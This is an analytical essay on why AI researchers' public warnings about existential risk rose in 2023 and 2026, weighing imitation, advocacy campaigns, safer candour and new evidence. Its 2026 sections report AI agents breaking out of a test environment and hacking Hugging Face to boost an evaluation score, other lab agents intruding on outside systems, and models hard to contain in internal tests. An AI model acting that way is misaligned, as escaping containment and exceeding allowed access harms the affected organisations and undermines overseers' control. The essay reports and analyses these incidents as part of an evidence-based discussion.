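Hinton was probably the field's fashion leader, if it had one. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia called his warning a "thunderclap" and told Toronto Life that people take notice because experts rarely change sides. Deferring to him may have been sensible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so their own evidence on the subject was weak.

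Critics were less kind. Whittaker told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious." Cho objected to what he called the "hero scientist" narrative and thought the letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top for a reason. He said that thousands of people had built the field together and that the two were just individuals with opinions.

Many of the signatories could not have been imitating Hinton, because they signed too early. Struckman and Kupiec write that the Future of Life Institute gathered hundreds of expert signatures weeks before it published the pause letter. That may overstate the gap, since the letter mentions GPT-4, which had come out only eight days earlier, but these people certainly signed before Hinton left Google. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, signed both that letter and the extinction statement. Russell, who also signed the statement, had published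 his book four years earlier. Researchers who first spoke up in late May are harder to judge, because by then everyone in the field had heard about both GPT-4 and Hinton.

The anonymous surveys are stronger evidence against a cascade across the whole field. If Hinton's warning had started one, private estimates of the danger should have risen by October, but they did not. He could still have persuaded a few hundred researchers, too few for the surveys to detect, or encouraged people who already agreed with him to say so.

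His influence was probably greatest outside the field. Within months he had talked with Canada's prime minister, the White House and advisers to the British prime minister. Few of the people he met could have assessed his argument about connection strengths themselves, so they had good reason to rely on his reputation.

### Worries that became easier to voice

The organisers of the extinction statement believed that many experts were keeping quiet. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes severe risks as difficult to talk about and says the statement aims to overcome that obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned. Common knowledge matters because a researcher who privately agrees with a hundred colleagues may stay silent until she knows that they agree, and that they know she does. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry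 Leaders Warn in Open Letter* cites Hendrycks as calling the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private. Sam Altman, however, had published a similar warning in 2015.

Some researchers did have something to lose. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto told Toronto Life that when he began to specialise in AI safety around 2021, he feared for his students' job prospects and his own career. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said anyone who had raised the subject a year earlier would have seemed insane.

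This explanation fits the surveys well. Many researchers were already concerned in 2022, so they could have begun to speak without raising their private estimates. But fear may not have been the reason they were quiet. Before ChatGPT, journalists seldom asked AI researchers about extinction, and nobody had emailed them a one-sentence statement to sign. Language researchers also did not underestimate their colleagues' concern about artificial general intelligence in 2022, which they probably would have done if most had been hiding it.

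The explanation does not fit Hinton. When PBS asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* documents that he told CBS in March, while still at Google, that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" before he changed his mind.

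Critics of AI's present harms may have faced worse consequences for speaking out. Fortune (2023) reports that Google forced out Margaret Mitchell after the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out then, when he had a position of power at the company.

### The campaign account

Nobody disputes that there was a campaign. The organisers wrote in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential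 risk from AI. VentureBeat notes that the Center for AI Safety received over 90 percent of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Other critics suggested that the warnings served the companies' interests. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told Heaven that making people fear your work is a good way to convince them it is powerful. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society suspected that the threat of regulation had pushed people to take a position. She argued that talk of a distant superintelligence could satisfy regulators without interfering with business.

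The Center for AI Safety is funded to warn about such risks and would probably have published something like the extinction statement whether or not the danger was real. The list of people who signed it is more informative. Altman and other company heads had a commercial motive, which makes their signatures weaker evidence, but Hinton, who had just given up his job, and university professors with no stake in a laboratory did not. Companies also had reasons to play the danger down. Meta's executives did not sign, and Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the debate "an absurd use of our time".

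Money alone also doesn't easily explain why the rise came in 2023. The donors had supported this work for years, and Bankman-Fried lost his fortune in November 2022, just before the rise began. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had raised the alarm in the 2010s, but AI researchers mostly paid little attention. By 2023 the organisers could point to a product that tens of millions of people had tried. A campaign can explain the wording of the letters, the number of signatures and much of the press coverage, but not why researchers answering an anonymous survey brought their forecasts forward by 13 years and left their estimates of extinction unchanged.

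### Those who did not move

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio and came to the opposite conclusion. He called existential fears "preposterous" and compared them to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Digital Trends reports that he did expect AI to surpass human intelligence, but only after years, if not decades.

Part of the disagreement is about what existing systems can do. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), Hinton said that it all depends on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. LeCun held that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton replied that, by this standard, astrophysicists could not understand black holes.

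They also disagree about danger. LeCun told Toronto Life that AI systems would not have destructive drives unless people built them in, and that he saw no reason anyone would. Hinton answers that nobody has to, because control helps a system pursue almost any goal. Nick Frosst, Hinton's first employee at Google's Toronto lab and a co-founder of Cohere, thought language models had no potential to "go rogue" because they only predict the next word. His company sells such models, so he had a commercial reason to reassure people, but he also knew the technology well.

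Hinton, Bengio and LeCun make a better sample than any list of signatories, because the prize committee chose them in 2018, before they disagreed in public. The sample therefore includes LeCun, who refused to sign, as well as Hinton and Bengio, who signed. When Toronto Life asked Hinton whom a layperson should believe, he joked that he "would go for the supermajority".

How good that advice is depends on whether the two converts made up their minds separately. In the earlier illustration, an optimist's conversion had a likelihood ratio of 6 and an optimist's refusal had a ratio of 0.74. If Hinton and Bengio judged independently, two conversions and one refusal would raise an outsider's belief in the danger from 5 percent to 58 percent. If Bengio mostly relied on Hinton's judgement, so that his conversion had a ratio of only 1.2, it would rise to 22 percent. Their accounts suggest that their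 judgements about timing were closer to independent. But they drew on many of the same arguments about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, so on that question a two-to-one majority is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged separately.

### How much each explanation can carry

| Test | What happened in 2023 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| What the swing followed | Hundreds of experts signed after ChatGPT came out but before Hinton left Google | New evidence or a campaign over imitation of Hinton |
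| Size of the swing | Expected dates moved 13 years, estimates of the danger hardly at all | New evidence, about timing |
| Separate groups | Several researchers in China signed the extinction statement, but everyone knew of the same chatbots | Undecided |
| Anonymous answers | Much concern already in 2022, and no clear rise by October 2023 | Safer candour, or a small minority who changed |
| Reasons | Hinton and Bengio gave partly different ones, while many pause signatories had other aims | New evidence for the two converts, a campaign for the signatures |
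| Lasting | Too soon to tell by the end of the year | Undecided |

New evidence can explain almost all of the shift in dates and most of what changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. It explains the public warnings less directly, because most researchers did not conclude from GPT-4 that advanced AI was more dangerous than they had thought. The warnings more likely came from existing concern, which people voiced once ChatGPT had made the subject respectable and the organisers had given them something to sign. The campaign's effect is hard to separate from the effect of speaking out becoming safer, since making it safer was one of the campaign's stated aims. Imitation can explain much of the attention from governments and the press, and perhaps some of the signatures after 1 May.

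The steady medians don't show whether the signatories changed their minds or voiced worries they already had. Suppose an outsider had thought three explanations equally likely: most of the field changed its mind about the danger, people voiced old worries, or a small, vocal minority changed its mind. If the survey results had a 10 percent chance of occurring under a mass change and a 90 percent chance under either alternative, the probability of a mass change falls to about 5 percent. The other two explanations remain equally likely, at about 47 percent each.

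To tell them apart, someone would have to find out what the signatories believed before ChatGPT, preferably from what they wrote at the time, since people tend to misremember their earlier views as having been right. Even that would not separate Hinton's influence from GPT-4's among those who changed their minds that May, because his warning came only seven weeks after the model's release, and many people who heard it had just tried the model.

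## Whether the concern could unwind

At the end of 2023, it was too soon to tell whether AI researchers' concern would last. It seemed to fade over the next two years, then returned more loudly in 2026.

Concern can unwind because researchers lower their estimates of the danger, or because they keep their estimates and stop talking about them, and the two look alike in the news. If researchers were lowering their estimates, the same anonymous question would get lower answers each year, and some of the people who had given warnings would withdraw them and explain why. If they were only talking less, there would be fewer letters and resignations, but anonymous answers would hold steady. The 2023 rise in concern was mostly an increase in how much people talked about the danger, so talk could drop more than the estimates could.

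Experts would have good reason to be less concerned about advanced AI if hostile testers had tried and failed to break a method of controlling it. But they could also voice less concern because a famous convert changed back, or because a government treated warnings as help for a rival country, even though neither would make AI any safer.

### The quieter years

Governments were the first to shift their attention away from AI safety. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but France called its February 2025 successor the AI Action Summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Two months later, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would transform society slowly, as electricity did, and that people could stay in control of it. The summit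 shows what politicians wanted to discuss, and the essay offers arguments, but neither measures what researchers believed.

People often cite a more relevant survey, from University College London, as evidence that researchers are not worried. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control, which the team counted separately. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

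The survey came out in March 2026, but researchers answered it in June and July 2024, so it cannot show how they reacted to anything since. Respondents also gave a ranking, not a probability. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and is certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation instead. The 3 percent is therefore compatible with the 5 percent median that AI Impacts found in 2023. The 3 percent also cannot show a decline, because no earlier survey included the same question.

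O'Donovan and colleagues would object that the probabilities are the weaker measure, since researchers can't foresee the future better than anyone else. The team says in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that its answers are valuable because they show how people close to the technology see its risks. The survey is informative on that narrower question, since anyone who had judged the field by the 2023 letters would have expected far more than 3 percent. But the sample has a weakness, because only 7.6 percent of the 99,516 authors invited started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 of those who started.

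Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of the same researchers thought companies should not develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent thought they should. AI Impacts had found opinion on speed almost evenly split in 2023. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, but the answers give no sign that researchers had become less cautious.

People who work on catastrophic risks were far more worried. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a small summit on these risks gave a median chance of 25 percent that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The organisers had invited people who already took such risks seriously, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. It also includes permanent loss of power without extinction, and one respondent put the chance of extinction alone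 below 10 percent. A critic pointed out that the organisers had circulated essays by influential members of the same circle, and some attendees read them before answering. The organisers thought many had answered before reading them. To the extent that the critic is right, the 59 answers are not independent judgments.

These attendees wanted to spend much more on preventing people from seizing power with AI's help, and slightly less on preventing AI from seizing power by itself. So concern can move from one danger to another without falling. Experts elsewhere remained fairly cheerful. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) describes a gap growing that spring between optimistic experts and an anxious public.

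### From July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, and that developers might have to pace their progress while society adapted.

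The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement gathered 1,171 signatures.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The same day, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

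Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the replies with their times, which make it possible to see who was answering whom.

| When | Who | What they said | Evidence they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 company employees | The world needs a way to slow AI development | Companies believe they are close to automating AI research |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Labs cannot responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer | No lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough |
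| 8 September | Coxon | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | What colleagues had told him, and the Hugging Face breach |
| 83 minutes later | Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | The chance is above 10 percent within a decade | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
| Within 5 hours | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | AI could go badly in several ways, and he has no figure for extinction | The pace of development |
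| 16 hours later | Anna Wang, Anthropic | Coxon's view is common among her peers | No viable plan for self-improving AI |
| 21 hours later | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | The fear is real and not marketing | His own fear, and what he expects of colleagues |
| 9 September | Hinton | 10 percent is a reasonable estimate for extinction | His own judgement |
| By 10 September | Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | His former job, which was to prevent it |

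Others joined in over the following weeks. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Late in the month the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonials from current and former staff. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

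### Imitation, an avalanche or new evidence

Some of this looks like imitation. Hubinger was answering Coxon, and Wolfe was answering Hubinger. The estimates cluster at 10 percent, a round number that is easy to repeat. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* remarks on how suddenly the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown after Coxon resigned.

But the warnings began too early for Coxon to have started them. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a list of the July statement's signatories six weeks before Coxon resigned, and it already contained 867 names. Altman had talked in July of pacing development, and Pachocki published his warning two days before Coxon's. Coxon was also an unlikely fashion leader. Hubinger had little reason to defer to him, since Hubinger was more senior and led the work most relevant to the question.

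The figures were not new either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or higher. Hubinger's figure is more alarming in one respect, because it covers only the next ten years.

Zeteo thought the staff sounded as if they had been holding back their views, which suggests an informational avalanche. But in an avalanche people reveal evidence, and Coxon's colleagues mostly revealed opinions. They said they were afraid, that their peers were too, and that nobody had an adequate plan. The posts show that the fear is sincere and fairly common, but they contain very little about what caused it. Some of the staff may have seen things they are not free to describe, in which case an outsider can give their judgement some extra weight but cannot check it.

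A better explanation is that it became safer for researchers to voice concerns they already had. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers pledge to pause their work under certain conditions, because many had concerns but carried on. When John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the July statement, he said it would help to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. After that, anyone at these companies who was worried knew that hundreds of others were too. Speaking openly was still risky, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (nearly a quarter) stayed anonymous, even though the statement did not ask anyone to stop.

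Coxon gave up more than most, telling Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. That is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because someone in a large group of worried people will resign sooner or later. Suppose each of the 1,171 signatories had a 1 in 500 chance of resigning publicly over safety within a year if the danger was small. The chance of at least one such resignation would be 90 percent. If the danger was large and each was three times as likely to resign, the chance would be 99.9 percent, so news of one resignation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

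Futurism describes an earlier resignation that year by an Anthropic employee named Sharma, who warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" and gave hardly any specifics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people said much the same as Coxon. He thinks the warning's reach and the political moment had changed, but not obviously the argument.

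Statements by company heads deserve less weight than those by their staff. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory outside audits. Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering about "catastrophic or existential risks", but companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

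An outsider also shouldn't count the nine experts on Zeteo's list as nine independent opinions, because they work, or worked, at a few companies that train similar systems, and they talk to each other. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.8 independent experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed a more separate group of former officials and retired officers. A majority thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The institute published this six days before Coxon resigned, so they were not following him. But the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey, and the result depends on how much risk each person would tolerate.

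New evidence best explains why the warnings grew in the summer of 2026, and the lower risk of speaking candidly best explains why so many people spoke within three days. Imitation probably had most of its effect on the public. Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views within a day or so, and few of its readers could judge his claims for themselves. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll from the following week in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. About half thought the AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

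### Whether there is more public evidence than in 2023

In 2023 the public evidence was mainly chatbots that anyone could try, plus arguments about what much better systems would do. Those arguments have changed little, but evidence now supports two parts of them.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that the idea of AI systems designing ever better successors was abstract and futuristic until recently. He thinks current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics, research and long tasks make it plausible. Progress has also outpaced cautious forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel surveyed in spring 2026 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. By December 2026, leading systems often finished tasks of that length, though not always that reliably.

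The other is about control. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on other organisations' systems within several months. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 mostly doubted that AI systems would seek power. The Hugging Face breach is relevant to that doubt because the agents gained unauthorised access in order to do better at a task. They were trying to raise their score, not gain power over people, so the breach supports only the first step of Hinton's argument.

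Suppose an outsider put the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI at 5 percent. She thought such incidents had an 80 percent chance of occurring by now if AI is headed for catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance if it is not. Her estimate should rise to 12 percent. She should not repeat the full update for each company, because all three build similar agents in similar ways, and the others may have found it easier to admit an intrusion once one company had.

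In October 2026 METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Hubinger had made a similar distinction; Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low". METR's finding is reassuring about 2026 but worrying about later years, because the main reason for the low risk disappears as models improve.

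Some of the evidence has become harder for outsiders to see. METR based part of its criticism on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. If Axios is right, these employees are reacting to tests rather than to Coxon. But readers can't check the tests themselves, and colleagues who see the same few tests are relying on the same evidence.

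*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, includes Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark among its authors. Hinton, Bengio and another author, Andrew Barto, had already signed the 2023 extinction statement, so the paper adds fewer new opinions than its long list of authors suggests. The participation of senior people at the companies concerned is new, though.

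### The case against alarm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the most useful opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), because they accept most of the evidence about AI's abilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They think society should reform its institutions and become more resilient.

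This would make AI's results in mathematics and programming, where most of the striking ones have come from, weaker evidence that it could run a company or deceive a government. It is less reassuring about the intrusions, since an agent can do damage without being good at open-ended work, and no organisation had to adopt it first. Resilience would help against intrusions whichever side is right about superintelligence.

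Researchers' views on speed may have moved away from this position. More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development in the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, compared with 35 to 40 percent who leaned towards slower progress in 2023 and 2024. The three surveys asked different questions, so wording may explain part of the difference. Someone can also want a slowdown without expecting a catastrophe, for example to give workers time to adapt.

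People who want a slowdown disagree about how much danger would remain. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that companies could make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and that companies should pause as soon as possible. Experts in a cascade would probably disagree less about this.

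### What should lower concern

As of early December 2026 there is no sign that the concern is unwinding, but three months is a short time. The table separates observations that would justify less concern from those that might only lead people to voice it less.

| Observation | Should concern fall? |
|---|---|
| Outside testers with full access find that much more capable systems behave well because of their training, not for lack of ability | Yes, a lot |
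| AI does most AI research for several years and progress does not speed up | Yes, about how soon the danger could arrive |
| AI stays poor at open-ended work while it improves at checkable tasks | Yes, for the same reason |
| Someone who gave a warning withdraws it and publishes results that others can repeat | Yes, as far as the results justify |
| A year passes without a reported intrusion | Somewhat, if companies have to report them |
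| A famous researcher changes back and gives no new reason | Hardly |
| AI shares crash | Hardly |
| Officials call warnings unpatriotic, or staff go quiet before a share sale | No |
| Newspapers and conferences move on to other subjects | No |

One panel of experts' concern about AI depends heavily on how fast it advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30 percent if it is slow.

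Political pressure could greatly affect what people say, but it should not change what they believe. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause because China would not, and President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. If lab employees fall silent after remarks like these, their silence will be evidence of the remarks' effect, not of a change in what the employees believe.

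Years without a catastrophe are easy to misread as strong evidence against the concern. Suppose an outsider is evenly split between Hubinger's view, taken as a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, and the view that there is no danger at all. The chance of surviving the decade is 90 percent on the first view and 100 percent on the second, so surviving it should lower the outsider's confidence in Hubinger's view only from 50 to 47 percent. Most people would probably lose interest long before the decade ended.

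A year without smaller incidents could show much more. The chance of a serious intrusion in the coming year might be 90 percent if AI agents are still hard to contain, and 40 percent if companies have largely solved the problem. A year without one would then lower a person's belief that agents are hard to contain from 50 percent to 14 percent. But if companies had an even chance of keeping any intrusion secret, a year without reports would lower it only to 41 percent. In September Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that his company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and that it was not the only company without one.
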